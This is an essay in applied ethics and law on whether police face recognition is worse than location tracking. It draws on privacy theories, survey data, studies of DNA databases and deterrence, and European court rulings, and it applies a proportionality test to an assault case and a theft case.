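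Location records are also less revealing when different companies hold them. A phone company's records identify a phone number, a bank's identify a card and a plate reader's identify a car. Bailey (2020), in *Facial Recognition and the Danger of Automated Authoritarianism*, wrote that the private databases tracking Americans were still "disparate and unconnected", which made it harder for the government to use them. A face can connect some of these records, because it can link camera footage of a person to a name.

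A face search may also reveal more than a name, depending on which photographs police search. A gallery of mugshots may reveal little else. But Bailey describes Clearview AI, a company that had copied more than 3 billion photographs from public websites. An officer who searches its database gets other photographs of the person and links to the pages where they appeared, which might show an employer, friends or children.

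A defender of face recognition can reply that there are many other ways to connect the records. Schneier points out that one card payment can attach a real name to previously anonymous tracking. De Montjoye's phone study showed that a few known places and times can also single someone out. If police can already link someone's records by phone number or home address, a face may not help them much.

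But police can use a face, unlike a phone number, to find someone in a street camera's footage. Face recognition therefore lets them search video that nobody would have had time to watch, and search their own cameras without asking a phone company for anything. These added abilities are a good reason to object to face tracking and to galleries like Clearview's, but a much weaker reason to object to a search that connects one picture with one mugshot and stores nothing else.

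### Leaving the phone at home

A woman who wants to see a lawyer about leaving her husband might leave her phone in the kitchen, take a bus and pay in cash. She isn't tracked that afternoon, although the nothing-left-to-lose argument assumes she is. If the cameras along her route recognise faces and store the results, she loses the privacy of the one journey she tried to hide.

Reiman saw this problem in 1995. Each system for collecting information can seem fairly harmless by itself because people can escape into parts of life it doesn't cover. But each new system will "close off yet another escape route", so together the systems reduce privacy more than one would expect from looking at them separately. The tenth measure seemed to reduce privacy the least in the earlier calculation, but it may reduce it the most if it closes the last escape route.

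In the *Carpenter* decision, Chief Justice John Roberts compared a mobile phone to a feature of human anatomy. Bailey replies that a face actually is part of the anatomy, and concludes that police should need a warrant to track people by their faces. The Century Foundation adds that face recognition can be used without people's consent and without notifying them.

One objection is that very few people use this freedom. Many need their phones for work, for a bus ticket or in case a child's school rings. People can also cover their faces, as the Midlothian robber did, but drivers can't legally remove their number plates. So the difference between a phone and a face may only be one of degree.

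The difference is still large. Leaving a phone behind takes one decision, but hiding a face means keeping it covered past every camera, and wearing a balaclava on a bus attracts more attention than not carrying a phone. A freedom can also be valuable even if people rarely use it. Most people never need a refuge with a secret address, but those who do need it badly. The ability to opt out of phone tracking is probably the most serious problem for the nothing-left-to-lose argument, because people who opt out still have privacy to lose, and they may have the strongest reasons to protect it.

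Other passengers can see the woman on the bus, but they don't know who she is. The Century Foundation calls this protection obscurity, and argues that democracy has relied on it for activities such as worship and protest. Police could always send an officer to follow her, but they had to pay for the officer's time, so they could follow only a few people. With face recognition, they can go from tracking dozens of people to tracking thousands at little extra cost.

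A right to obscurity in public would limit how easily the authorities could identify everyone in a street, though people could still be seen. The Century Foundation doesn't want to ban face recognition, which can also find missing people, but favours limits such as requiring a judge's approval.

### Sharing a location with a map but not with the police

People who let a map app use their location for directions aren't agreeing to help with a police investigation. This matters because, according to Nissenbaum's theory of privacy as contextual integrity, information about people should flow in ways that fit the norms of the setting it comes from, such as medicine, friendship or commerce.

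To judge whether a flow of information fits its context, we have to specify whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and the conditions under which it is shared. When a detective obtains location data from a map company, the person and the kind of information stay the same, but the recipient and the conditions change. So if someone accepts that a map company has her location, we can infer little about whether she accepts a police search of it.

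But she may accept the search too. Nissenbaum gives a warrant as one example of a condition for passing information to someone else, and most people expect police to collect some information about crimes. There is also evidence that Americans are more willing to share their location with a police agency than with a company.

In *What Is It About Location?*, Martin and Nissenbaum (2020) surveyed about 1,500 people from a nationally representative panel. Each rated 30 short scenarios on a scale from −100 (definitely not OK) to +100 (definitely OK). In every scenario, someone obtained location data and used it to work out whether a person had been at a particular place, such as a clinic or a shoe shop. Some respondents also read how long the tracking lasted, and others read both how long it lasted and what the data would reveal about the person, such as whether they had a chronic illness.

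The table shows how many points faces, phones and number plates each added to the survey's rating, compared with location tags on social media posts.

| Source of the location | Place only | With duration | With duration and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras with face recognition | −4.0 | −5.1 | −2.8 |
| Phone signal | −0.2 | −7.3 | −0.7 |
| Plate readers | −6.5 | −7.4 | −3.4 |

These differences are small on a 200-point scale, and they don't consistently favour phones over faces. Respondents cared much more about who received the data. When the scenario mentioned only the place, they gave the FBI an average rating of about 0 and commercial services such as Yelp about −47. The FBI's rating fell to −11 when the scenario included duration and to −36 when it also included an inference, while the rating for companies hardly changed.

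People in the survey disliked tracking by both companies and police, and they disliked police tracking much more once they read what it would reveal. The law professor Julie Cohen argues that people tend to think of privacy as a matter of being visible, which makes it easy to overlook tracking that doesn't involve watching anyone. That might help explain why cameras get so much attention. But Martin and Nissenbaum's respondents, who read about both cameras and phones, rated them about the same, so the survey gives little support to the idea that the public finds face recognition especially objectionable.

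However, the scenarios never mentioned a crime, and they described using face recognition to follow a person's movements. The survey didn't measure what people think of using it to identify a robber from an image. Martin and Nissenbaum also did the survey before Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, and later reports of false matches may have changed people's minds.

### Mrs Aremac at her window

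All of these objections assume that people have some privacy to lose on a public street. A defender of face recognition could deny this, since anyone is allowed to look at a passer-by.

The philosopher Jesper Ryberg made a similar argument about security cameras in 2007. He imagined Mrs Aremac, an old woman who can no longer go out and spends her days watching the street from her window. She doesn't violate anyone's right to privacy, so Ryberg asked why a camera in the same position would. He accepted that people can have legitimate interests in privacy in public, and that cameras might be wrong for other reasons.

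Lever (2007), in *Mrs. Aremac and the Camera*, replies that Ryberg leaves out the difference in power. Mrs Aremac watches because she is lonely, and her watching doesn't affect what other people can do. But the police watch to enforce the law, and what they see can lead to someone losing their liberty, so a government needs a justification for watching a street and Mrs Aremac doesn't. The government would also need one to post a police sentry at the end of her road, even if the sentry saw exactly what she did.

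Lever adds that Mrs Aremac daydreams and looks away, while a camera watches steadily and may keep what it records. She compares the camera to a prying neighbour who spends less time at the window but notices much more. She also worries that using cameras may mean treating everyone as a potential criminal, although she isn't sure that it must. Ryberg had pointed out that few people object to a police officer patrolling the streets to prevent crime. Lever answers that an officer, unlike a camera, can also help people in trouble.

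She doesn't conclude that cameras violate the right to privacy. To settle that, we would need to know how much they help against serious crime and whether police could get the same benefit with less intrusion. But she does show that we can infer very little about police surveillance from the fact that an old woman does nothing wrong by looking out of her window.

Face recognition further weakens the comparison with Mrs Aremac. To match a city-wide network, she would have to know the name of everyone who passed, remember every date and time, and share her notes with thousands of other old women, and few people would want to live on a street where they were watched that closely.

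### What different accounts of privacy imply

How much privacy a search takes away depends partly on what privacy is. Three cases can illustrate this: a search of mugshots for one robber's face, a live scan that compares everyone in a crowd with a watchlist, and a year of phone location records that police can search.

Charles Fried thought privacy was control over who has access to us. Reiman objects that custom forbids people to use the toilet in public, so they don't really control who sees them there, yet someone who spies on them plainly invades their privacy. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2021), in *Privacy Rights, and Why Negative Control is Not a Dead End*, defend a narrower version of the control theory, in which privacy is roughly the ability to keep others out. On either version, the live scan looks bad because nobody in the crowd can withhold their face. It could even be worse than the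 year of phone records, if the phone's owner chose to keep the records and can delete them. The mugshot search takes away control over one fact, although the people in the gallery had no say either.

Reiman defines privacy as other people's lack of access to you, whether or not you control that access. By this definition, the mugshot search reduces privacy only a little, since police learn one name and look at perhaps a few dozen faces. The live scan may also have little effect on most people's privacy if the software immediately deletes the scans of everyone who doesn't match. The record of a year's movements is much worse, and leaving the file unopened doesn't help much, because officials who can open it whenever they like already have access.

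Reiman compares this to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's plan for a circular prison in which one guard could see into every cell. Prisoners would behave even when the guardhouse was empty, because they could never tell whether anyone was inside. Reiman is most interested in the guard's ability to see everyone from a single point. A free person's public life is normally scattered among many places and witnesses, which gives her privacy even though strangers can see each act. A database of movements gathers this scattered information in one place.

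Not everyone agrees that harmless observations can become wrong when they are gathered or prolonged. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that if an act doesn't violate a right to privacy, doing it for longer can't either, and they apply this to stalking. *Why Extending Actions through Time Can Violate a Moral Right to Privacy* defends the opposite view, which Reiman's point about scattered acts seems to support. Seeing a woman once outside a cancer clinic reveals almost nothing, but seeing her there every Tuesday for three months probably reveals that she is a patient or works there.

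Martin and Nissenbaum's results fit this too. Ratings fell as tracking went on longer, but duration mattered much less once the scenario stated what the data revealed. They suggest that people who worry about long tracking are really worried about what others can infer from it. But the evidence is mixed, since they also cite an earlier survey by Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz in which it made almost no difference whether police tracked a car for a day or a month.

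Under contextual integrity, the answer depends on where the data came from. Police took the mugshots for police work, so searching them stays within the same setting. But people supplied their driving licence photographs in order to drive, and Clearview's pictures came from people's social lives. The year of phone records moves from commerce to policing. The live scan changes who can see whom. Nissenbaum notes that on an ordinary street you can see the people who see you, but a camera removes that reciprocity. In an earlier article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that public surveillance violates a right to privacy and can even amount to tyranny.

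Nissenbaum's theory has a weakness here. It starts with a presumption in favour of established norms, so if companies and police track everyone for long enough, tracking might become the norm and be presumed acceptable. That would be a slow version of the nothing-left-to-lose argument. Nissenbaum answers that the presumption can be overturned, because an established practice must still serve people's interests, respect political values such as freedom of speech, and support the purposes of the setting. She admits that critics may say practices become established because they suit the powerful.

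The remaining account is about power more than information. Political philosophers call a person dominated if someone else can interfere with her whenever he likes, even if he never does. On this account, an unopened file can violate privacy because of who could open it. Reiman comes close to this view when he says that what matters is that others don't have access to you "at their discretion". Lever worries about governments that can check people's identities and activities at will.

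On this account, the mugshot search is fairly harmless if an officer must give a reason that someone else checks, but much less so if any officer can search any face out of curiosity. The harm of the live scan depends heavily on who decides which names go on the watchlist. The year of movement records is the worst of the three, because it gives officials power over everyone in the database before anyone has committed a crime.

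Rules can reduce that power, but Reiman doubts that they can remove it. He observes that when Thomas Hobbes defended absolute monarchy, crossing England from west to east took about a week, so a king with no legal limits could intrude on his subjects less than a modern American president bound by the Constitution can. If Reiman is right, deleting records protects people more reliably than forbidding officials to read them.

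The law professor William Simon points out in Boston Review that most law enforcement infringes privacy, and that one could object to almost any police power because officials might use it too broadly. So the possibility of misuse can't settle the question. It is more useful to ask how many people a power covers, and who can stop an official from using it without a good reason.

### Comparing like with like

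On most of these accounts, the mugshot search is the mildest of the three cases and the year of phone movements is the worst. This ranking compares a narrow use of face recognition with a very broad use of location data, so it doesn't show that face recognition is milder in general.

One could easily choose examples that reverse the result. Suppose police check a suspect's alibi by asking a phone company which mast his phone was using between four and five o'clock. They learn roughly where one person was for an hour. Now suppose they enter his name into a camera network and retrieve every clip of him from the past year. The face search reveals far more, and the network could produce a similar history for anyone else whose face it can recognise.

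The nothing-left-to-lose argument is therefore strongest for a single search of a crime image against mugshots, when the person in the image was carrying a tracked phone. It is much weaker for live scanning and face tracking, and it fails for people who left their phones at home. Police cannot always keep these uses apart by choosing the right equipment, since the New Orleans camera network could be used for all of them.

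## Would it be good if almost every crime could be traced?

Suppose location tracking improved so much that police could trace almost every burglar, robber and attacker within a day. Victims would usually find out who had harmed them, and police would have less reason to stop people on a hunch. The replacement argument assumes that such a world is worth aiming for, and some writers have defended versions of it.

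### Taylor's locked archive

In a 2005 article, *In Praise of Big Brother*, the philosopher James Stacey Taylor argued that the state should keep all its citizens "under surveillance at all times and in all places". In *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy* (2022), Königs quotes this as a rare wholehearted endorsement of such surveillance.

A student essay, *The Consequence of Expectation* (2021), summarises Taylor's reasoning. He starts from the premise, which most people accept, that after a crime the state may find out what happened and a judge may order someone to reveal what they know. If the state may gather information about an event afterwards, Taylor argues, it may also record the event as it happens. He concludes that the state has to record everything, because nobody can tell in advance which information a court will need.

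Taylor wants officials to store the recordings and look only at the parts they need for a legal purpose. He expects the archive to deter most crime, since few people offend if they think the police will catch them. He also thinks it would make justice more equal, because rich defendants could no longer use their money to escape it. The student essay objects that they could still pay for bail and better lawyers. Taylor argues that abuse of the system reflects badly on the abuser more than on the system itself, and that the benefits outweigh it.

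Taylor's argument from witnesses to recordings is weaker than it looks, because a witness tells police about one event, while his archive would also record everything else everyone did that day, most of which is no business of a court. His case therefore depends heavily on whether the state can keep the archive locked.

### Brin's two cities

The science fiction writer David Brin would rather open the archive to everyone. In *Chapter One* of *The Transparent Society*, written in the late 1990s, he imagines two cities where cameras on every lamp post have almost ended street crime. Only the police see the pictures in the first city, while anyone in the second can view any street camera from a wristwatch. The second city also has cameras in police headquarters, so citizens can check that the officers in the control room are looking for violent crime and nothing else. An officer there who arrests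 a teenage shoplifter does it carefully, because she knows many people may be watching.

Brin thought it was too late to stop the cameras, so people could only choose who would control them. He argued that criticism is the best cure for error and that powerful people hate it, so everyone else needs to be able to see what they are doing. Such scrutiny deals with a weakness in Taylor's plan, which relies on officials to restrain other officials.

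But Brin's second city would be dangerous for some of its residents. Brin asks whether criminals might use the cameras to follow someone home, and whether anyone should be able to search a crowd for a particular face. The woman who left her phone in the kitchen to visit a lawyer would have to hide from her husband as well as from the police. In *Privacy and Power*, Schneier (2008) replies that surveillance of everyone without cause fosters control. Letting both sides watch doesn't make them equal, since a man who sees an officer searching his records still can't arrest the officer. A city could install cameras in police headquarters, the most attractive part of Brin's proposal, without letting everyone watch the streets.

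### Certain detection and shorter sentences

A more practical argument for tracing crime is that it could make punishment milder. A 10% chance of four years in prison and a 40% chance of one year both average 0.4 years per crime. If offenders care more about the chance of prison than the length of the sentence, the second will deter them better, and it will do less damage to each person who goes to prison.

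DNA databases can be used to test whether a higher chance of detection deters people. Once police have someone's DNA profile, they can match it to traces from later crimes, but the sentence for those crimes stays the same. *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021) studies a large expansion of Denmark's database. The expansion raised an offender's average chance of being in the database from 4% to almost 40%, according to a passage from the paper that appears in *Economics or esoterics?* (2021).

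Registration reduced reoffending within the following year by up to 42%. Anker and her colleagues estimated that a 1% higher probability of detection reduces crime by more than 2%. Registered offenders were more likely to find work, enrol in education and live in a stable family. The Manhattan Institute (2020) reports that the fall in new convictions lasted at least three years.

Jennifer Doleac, one of the three, had earlier studied seven American states between 1994 and 2005. According to Popular Science's *DNA databases may deter criminals, but at what cost?*, violent offenders who gave a DNA sample were 17% less likely to reoffend within five years of release, and serious property offenders were 6% less likely. She had expected no deterrent effect.

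The Danish estimate implies that better detection would lead to slightly fewer convictions, even if sentences stayed the same length. Suppose police solve 10% of 1,000 burglaries a year, or 100. If the detection rate rises by 1%, to 10.1%, and burglaries fall by 2%, to 980, police will solve about 99.

Extending this estimate to a world where nearly every crime can be traced would be a mistake. If the same relationship held while detection doubled, crime would fall by about three quarters, but one Danish study is far too little evidence for so large a prediction. The people in the study had also given police their DNA, so, like the tag wearers, they had more reason to expect detection than someone who only carries a phone. In these studies, the chance of detection changed but the length of sentences did not, so they show that detection deters people, but not that it deters them better than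 harsh punishment does.

Legislators would not have to shorten sentences if police solved more crimes. If detection doubled, crime fell by only a fifth and sentences stayed the same, courts would impose 60% more prison time in total.

DNA databases are also much less intrusive than a record of everyone's movements. In Brookings' *DNA databases deter crime without filling prisons*, Doleac writes that DNA profiling reduces privacy very little compared with cameras and GPS monitoring. The evidence that detection deters crime may therefore be a better argument for DNA databases than for tracking everyone.

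### When searches become cheap

Even with perfect records, police could not trace every crime today, because somebody has to search the records. O Lachtnain notes that a murder might justify dozens of detectives spending months on data, while a bicycle theft will not. Suppose an analyst needs 40 hours, at £30 an hour, to follow a suspect through a city's camera footage. Police might well spend £1,200 to find a murderer, but not to find someone who stole a £300 bicycle. If software could do the same work for £2, they could afford to look for the bicycle thief, and also for people who drop litter.

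O Lachtnain points out that language models can already summarise thousands of documents and that other software can scan hundreds of hours of video. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes how AI agents could look for tax evasion, or watch street cameras for traffic offences and issue fines.

Tracing almost every crime would be good in many ways. A stolen bicycle can matter a great deal to its owner, and victims of small crimes often get no help. But a shortage of detectives also protects people from excessive policing. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, argues that limited capacity makes police and prosecutors concentrate on the cases that matter most. Once software has flagged a minor offence, they may find it harder to ignore. He cites research showing that officers often turned off their plate readers because they couldn't follow up all the alerts. A system that posts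 fines automatically could follow up every one.

Courts and prisons are unlikely to become cheaper as quickly as searches, so the first offences that governments enforce fully will probably be ones they can punish with a penalty sent by post. Custers reports that the Netherlands recorded 7.8 million traffic offences in 2020, nearly one for every two residents, even though the country was far from tracking everyone.

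### Laws written for partial enforcement

Edward Snowden, who exposed American mass surveillance in 2013, wrote that total automated enforcement of all pet-ownership laws, for example, "would be intolerable". Königs agrees that we should not want the state to enforce every law consistently.

One problem is that a penalty may be reasonable only if most offenders escape it. Suppose the fine for speeding is £100 and police catch speeding drivers one time in a hundred. Someone who speeds 200 times a year will pay about £200. If cameras caught him every time, he would pay £20,000. He would presumably slow down, which is the purpose of the fine, but he would still be fined every time he sped through inattention.

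Exceptions are another problem. Custers describes a man caught speeding whose wife's waters had just broken. A speed camera can't take that into account, though a judge can cancel his fine. When Iowa debated banning traffic cameras, supporters of the ban argued that drivers should have "a sporting chance" of getting away with speeding.

Full tracing could also leave almost everyone with a record of some offence. O Lachtnain asks how that would affect decisions about jobs, housing and immigration.

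Defenders of full enforcement can reply that partial enforcement is unfair too. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that when officials have too many offences to pursue them all, they can choose a person first and look for an offence afterwards. If the state punished every offender, officials would lose that choice, and a politician's son would get the same fine as anyone else.

This is a good reply if tracing leads to uniform punishment, but it may not. If software found evidence against a million people and the courts had time for 50,000 cases, officials would have to choose whom to prosecute. They would have far more people to choose from than before, and better evidence against each of them, so selective enforcement would be easier.

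Another reply is that full enforcement would get bad laws repealed. If every driver were fined for going two miles an hour over the limit, legislators would soon receive complaints. That might work for laws that annoy most voters. It is much less likely to help when a law affects a small and unpopular group, since the majority may be happy with its enforcement.

### Lawbreaking that people later approve of

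Minnesota's sodomy laws effectively made homosexuality illegal until 2001, and the state legalised same-sex marriage in 2013. An essay quoted in Schneier's *The Value of Breaking the Law* argues that this reform, like the legalisation of marijuana in Colorado and Washington, would probably not have happened if the police had caught every offender. People would have had little chance to meet gay couples and see that there was nothing wrong with them.

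O Lachtnain gives more extreme examples, including fugitive slaves and people who hid Jews from the Nazis. Custers adds that opponents of apartheid in South Africa faced unfair laws and an unfair procedure for changing them, so they often had to break the law before anyone would negotiate with them. He also says that many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed them. The period without enforcement let those countries see how they managed without the laws.

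However, tracing would not affect all these people equally. Someone who commits civil disobedience usually breaks the law in public and may want to be arrested, so a location record adds little, but a family hiding refugees depends on nobody finding out. Tracing still leaves people free to disobey and accept the consequences. In *Lecture I* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar treats this freedom as an accidental virtue of law and contrasts it with technology that makes disobedience impossible.

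The obvious reply is that most crime isn't dissent. *Position* (2026), an article about AI and human values, points out that most lawbreaking, such as fraud, theft and intimidation, is self-interested. That is surely right, and the victims of those crimes have a strong claim to protection. But we can't simply count the crimes on each side, because a small number of justified crimes may do a great deal of good. A more promising reply is to use tracing only for crimes such as murder and robbery, which would leave most of this dissent alone for as long as the government kept the list short.

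### Avoiding lawful meetings

People may also give up things that are legal. Schneier (2018) argues in *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* that people under surveillance censor themselves and conform, which slows social progress. A nurse might skip a union meeting if she thought her employer could one day find out. The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson told Bolts that mass surveillance makes us live "as if we were all guilty" (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once Surveillance*, 2026).

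Taylor could answer that recording people doesn't accuse them of anything, and that a court would still presume a defendant innocent. But the nurse isn't worried about a trial. She will decide whether to go to the meeting based on what she believes about the archive, and she can't check how secure it is.

If surveillance deters crime, it probably deters some lawful behaviour too. In the survey of tagged people in London, those who said the tag had deterred them were more likely to mention being monitored than worrying about getting caught, so being watched may change what people do even when they aren't thinking much about punishment. But these people had convictions and wore ankle tags, so we can't use the survey to estimate how many nurses would stay at home.

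This effect is hard to measure because there is no record of people who decided not to attend a meeting. Surveys are easy to run, but some people who say cameras would put them off would go anyway. A better study would compare changes in attendance at similar meetings in cities with and without a new tracking system.

The fear is reasonable in some places. INCLO's *Surveillance and Democracy* (2021), a report by a network of civil liberties groups, describes a Russian human rights advocate whom the authorities repeatedly detained. He eventually learned that he was listed in the national surveillance database, in a section for "human rights activists".

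### Misuse and new purposes

Some officials misuse data for private reasons. Königs cites reports that employees of the U.S. National Security Agency used its surveillance tools to spy on their partners. If people with that much training and supervision did it, we can expect some of the many thousands of officers with access to plate readers or face searches to do it too. Taylor replies that we should blame the abuser and not the system, but that does little to help the partner who was spied on.

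His reply works even less well when the agency itself, rather than a rogue employee, is responsible. The FBI wiretapped Martin Luther King. More recently, U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement used face recognition to search millions of driving licence photographs without seeking court approval, possibly to find undocumented immigrants. The Drug Enforcement Administration used a vast database of AT&T phone records in drug cases, and the public learned of this only by accident.

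The licence photographs also show how data collected for one purpose comes to serve another. The same happened to phone records during the pandemic, when Taiwan's government worked with phone companies to track people in quarantine and alert the authorities when someone left the place where they were supposed to stay. Many people may think this was justified, and a new purpose can be better than the original one. But the phones' owners had no say in the change, and it took very little time because the records already existed.

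Königs is particularly worried about what happens if a democracy decays. A government that people trust may build an archive to catch robbers, and a later government may use it to find its opponents. Criminals may also get hold of the data. Königs cites security breaches that exposed the data of 50 million people in Turkey and 223 million in Brazil.

### Narrower laws, audits and deletion

One remedy is to repeal or narrow bad laws before making them easy to enforce. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (2026), a study of local American laws, suggests where to begin. It rates a law as giving officials more discretion if many people could break it and its wording lets officials choose whom to enforce it against. A vague ban on loitering would presumably score high. Narrowing such laws would be worthwhile even without tracking. But legislators can't know which of today's laws will seem unjust in thirty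 years, and a later legislature can always pass new unjust ones.

Police forces can also log every search and have an outside auditor check the logs. Suppose the auditor examines a random 1% of searches. An officer who looks up his former girlfriend once will almost certainly escape notice, but if he does it 50 times, the auditor has about a 39% chance of examining at least one of those searches. Software could check every search for links to the officer's own family and address, which would make him much more likely to be noticed. If the certainty of being caught deters burglars, it should deter police officers too. Such checks are a modest version of Brin's cameras in the control room, and they don't expose anyone else's movements.

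An audit is much less useful against a search that the agency itself wanted. If immigration officers search licence photographs on their managers' orders, the log may show nothing irregular. To prevent such searches, someone outside the agency, such as a judge, must be able to refuse them beforehand.

A rule that limits only which records people may look at would still let software read everyone's records every night and show officers only the apparent offenders. No human would see an innocent person's file, but the state would be close to full enforcement. To prevent this, the rule has to count a search by software as a search.

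Königs thinks that good enough restrictions would, in principle, answer the objection to collecting the records at all. He imagines a perfectly benevolent state in which nobody can look at the data improperly, the laws are just, and there is no risk that any of this will change. He admits that even this state makes him uneasy, but he can't find anything wrong with its surveillance and thinks we should welcome it. In his view, losing control of our data is bad mainly because someone may look at it or misuse it. If a stranger kept your diary for half an hour without opening it, you would be frightened, but you might not have lost any privacy.

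Someone who thinks that being in another person's power is itself a harm will disagree with Königs about the diary. But even if he is right, no real state can guarantee how its data will be used in the future, as his perfect state can. An archive that keeps ten years of movements is safe only if everyone who controls it during those years respects the restrictions. Königs himself concludes that the risk of access and misuse is reason enough to worry about mass collection in practice.

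Deleting the records is the only remedy that doesn't depend on later officials behaving well. If a city keeps location records for 30 days, a new government can search the past month but not the past decade. Thirty days would have been just long enough for the Midlothian detective, but it would be too short for many crimes that victims report months or years later, and deleting the records would erase some innocent people's alibis. A shorter limit would make the archive less useful for what Taylor wanted it to do.

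## What does proportionality require when both methods are available?

Courts in Britain and the rest of Europe use a test called proportionality to decide whether police may intrude on someone's privacy. British judges usually take its wording from *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)*, a 2013 case about sanctions on an Iranian bank. The test has four steps:

1. The police must have an aim important enough to justify limiting a right.
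2. Their method must be capable of advancing that aim.
3. There must be no less intrusive method that they could use without seriously compromising the aim.
4. The benefits must outweigh the harm to the people affected.

The replacement argument belongs in the third step, necessity. If phone records would identify a robber, police don't need to search for his face. The nothing-left-to-lose argument belongs in the fourth step, because its premise is that a face search does people so little harm that almost any benefit outweighs it.

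But another method makes face recognition unnecessary only if police can use it, the law allows it, it works about as well, and it is less intrusive. Police lost the use of Google's location records when the company moved them to users' phones. Bulk tracking is often no less intrusive than face recognition, since a search of everyone's movements can reveal far more than a search for one face. In that case, the option of tracking gives police no reason to give up face recognition.

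Using location tracking gives police no reason to adopt face recognition as well, just as hiding a camera in a tenant's kitchen gives a landlord no right to add another in the hall.

Necessity also requires police to justify each method against the other. If they want phone records, they should have to explain why a face search wouldn't be enough. Before using either, they should consider ordinary detective work, which in Trevis Williams's case might have meant calling Amazon. So when both methods are available, police can often use proportionality to decide which to try first, but it will rarely justify replacing one with the other everywhere.

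### More intrusion, more justification

The fourth step doesn't specify how strong a reason police need. Christopher Slobogin, an American law professor, argued in *Privacy at Risk* (2007) that the more intrusive the method, the stronger the justification should be. He objected to requiring strong evidence for anything that counts as a search and none for anything else. On his view, modest suspicion might be enough to look at an hour of someone's movements, but police would need much more to look at a year of them.

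Slobogin used surveys to ask people how intrusive different methods are. That is better than relying on judges' intuitions, though such ratings can depend heavily on wording. In Martin and Nissenbaum's survey, for example, people became much less willing to let the FBI track someone once they read what the tracking would reveal.

Slobogin's proportionality principle is easiest to apply when police already suspect somebody. Before a reverse search, they have no evidence against any particular person, so they can't match the strength of their evidence to the intrusiveness of the search. Slobogin argues that when police search whole groups, a legislature should authorise the programme and police should apply it evenly, so that the burden doesn't fall only on people with little political influence. One could also extend the principle to consider how likely the search is to find the offender and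 how much it will reveal about everyone else.

The British government has used similar language. In a December 2025 statement to the UK Parliament about a consultation on face recognition, a minister asked how to keep its use "demonstrably proportionate to the seriousness of the harm".

### An assault outside a football ground

Suppose a man breaks someone's jaw outside a football ground at ten at night and runs away. A bystander's video shows his face clearly, but nobody knows his name. About 3,000 people were within 150 metres of the attack at some point during that hour.

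Police could search a gallery of 12 million portraits and look at the 20 most similar faces. If the attacker has a 60% chance of being in the gallery, and the software has a 95% chance of finding him if he is, the search will succeed about 57% of the time. Suppose also that a company still keeps precise location records for a third of the public, as Google used to, and that the nearest masts logged 15,000 phones. Police could also add the attacker's picture to a watchlist and scan 40,000 people at the next match, with perhaps a one in five chance of finding him.

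For live scanning, the comparison uses London's rules, which the High Court describes in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The software immediately deletes the face data of anyone it doesn't match and blurs their faces on the operator's screen. Police delete the footage within 31 days.

| Method | People searched | What police learn about innocent people | What police keep | Chance of success |
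|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face search | 12 million by software, 20 by an examiner | Names and photographs of about 20 lookalikes | The list of candidates | About 57% |
| One-hour geofence | About 1,000 phones | Precise movements, at first without names | Movements of all 1,000 phones | At most 33% |
| Tower dump | About 15,000 phones | Phone numbers and rough locations | The whole list | At most 90% |
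| Live scanning | 40,000 by software | Almost nothing, unless there is an alert | Footage for up to 31 days | About 20% |

The percentages for the geofence and the tower dump measure only the chance that the attacker's phone is on the list. Police would still have to work out which phone is his. If the video shows him running north at 10:04, they might cut the geofence list to a few dozen phones. They couldn't do the same with the tower dump, because its locations are too rough.

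For privacy, it seems fairer to count the people about whom an officer learns something than everyone whose data a computer checks. That gives about 20 for the face search, 1,000 for the geofence and 15,000 for the tower dump. The face search would involve by far the most people if we counted everyone whose portrait the software compares, but then we should also count every account that a company checks to answer a geofence warrant. In Google's case, that was hundreds of millions.

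A broken jaw is serious enough to justify the face search. That search is also more likely to succeed than the geofence and reveals less about fewer people, so the replacement argument fails in this case. Police should still show the picture to the ground's stewards first, since one of them may recognise him. Publishing the picture can be more intrusive than a face search that only a few officers see, because it would present him to millions of people as a suspected attacker before anyone had checked the facts.

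If the face search finds nobody, the other methods become easier to justify. A geofence limited to ten minutes and the attacker's escape route might then be necessary, although it wasn't before the search failed. If he had worn a scarf over his face, police might reasonably have started with the geofence.

### A shop theft

Now suppose a camera films a man stealing £60 of meat from a supermarket. A face search reveals just as much about the 20 lookalikes as it did after the assault, but the benefit of solving the crime is much smaller. The search may still be proportionate if the shop's staff don't know the man and police check any match carefully. An innocent man who spends two days in a cell suffers about as much whether police suspect him of theft or assault, so police should require equally strong corroboration for the lesser crime.

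Collecting 15,000 phone numbers to find the thief would clearly be disproportionate, and so would scanning 40,000 faces for him alone. Police could fairly reply that they use live cameras to look for many offenders at once, and that a hundred small thefts add up to a serious problem. But they should then weigh the combined harm of those thefts against the total number of people scanned.

### One search and the system behind it

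The face search did well in this comparison partly because the gallery already existed. One more search of the records that police or companies already keep may be proportionate even if keeping those records is not, and the reverse may also be true.

Suppose a city records the movements of a million people, and police use the archive to solve ten serious assaults a year that they would otherwise not solve. A judge considering one of these assaults knows that the victim was badly injured and that the archive will exist whatever she decides, so she allows the search. Nine other judges do the same. None of them has asked whether it is worth recording 100,000 people for a year to solve one assault.

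The opposite mistake is to count the intrusion of the whole archive against each search. If the archive helps in ten cases, that intrusion should be divided among all ten. Someone needs to judge the system by everything it does, including the searches that fail, and a legislature can usually do that better than a judge considering a single application.

Courts have sometimes judged the lawfulness of a whole database. In *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights decided that Britain could not indefinitely keep the DNA and fingerprints of people who had not been convicted. In 2012 the High Court found that the way London's police kept custody photographs of such people was also unlawful. The gallery in the assault case would have to meet the same standard, even if each search of it were only mildly intrusive.

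### Keeping everyone's phone records

The EU's Court of Justice has applied this reasoning to phone locations. In 2014, it struck down an EU law that required phone companies to keep records of all their customers' communications for six months to two years. Digital Rights Ireland, the group that O Lachtnain directs, brought the case.

In 2015 an Irish jury convicted Graham Dwyer of murdering Elaine O'Hara, after prosecutors relied on phone location records to link him to phones used to contact her. He challenged the Irish law under which the phone company had kept the records. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that EU countries may not require companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. The Irish Supreme Court still upheld his conviction in 2024.

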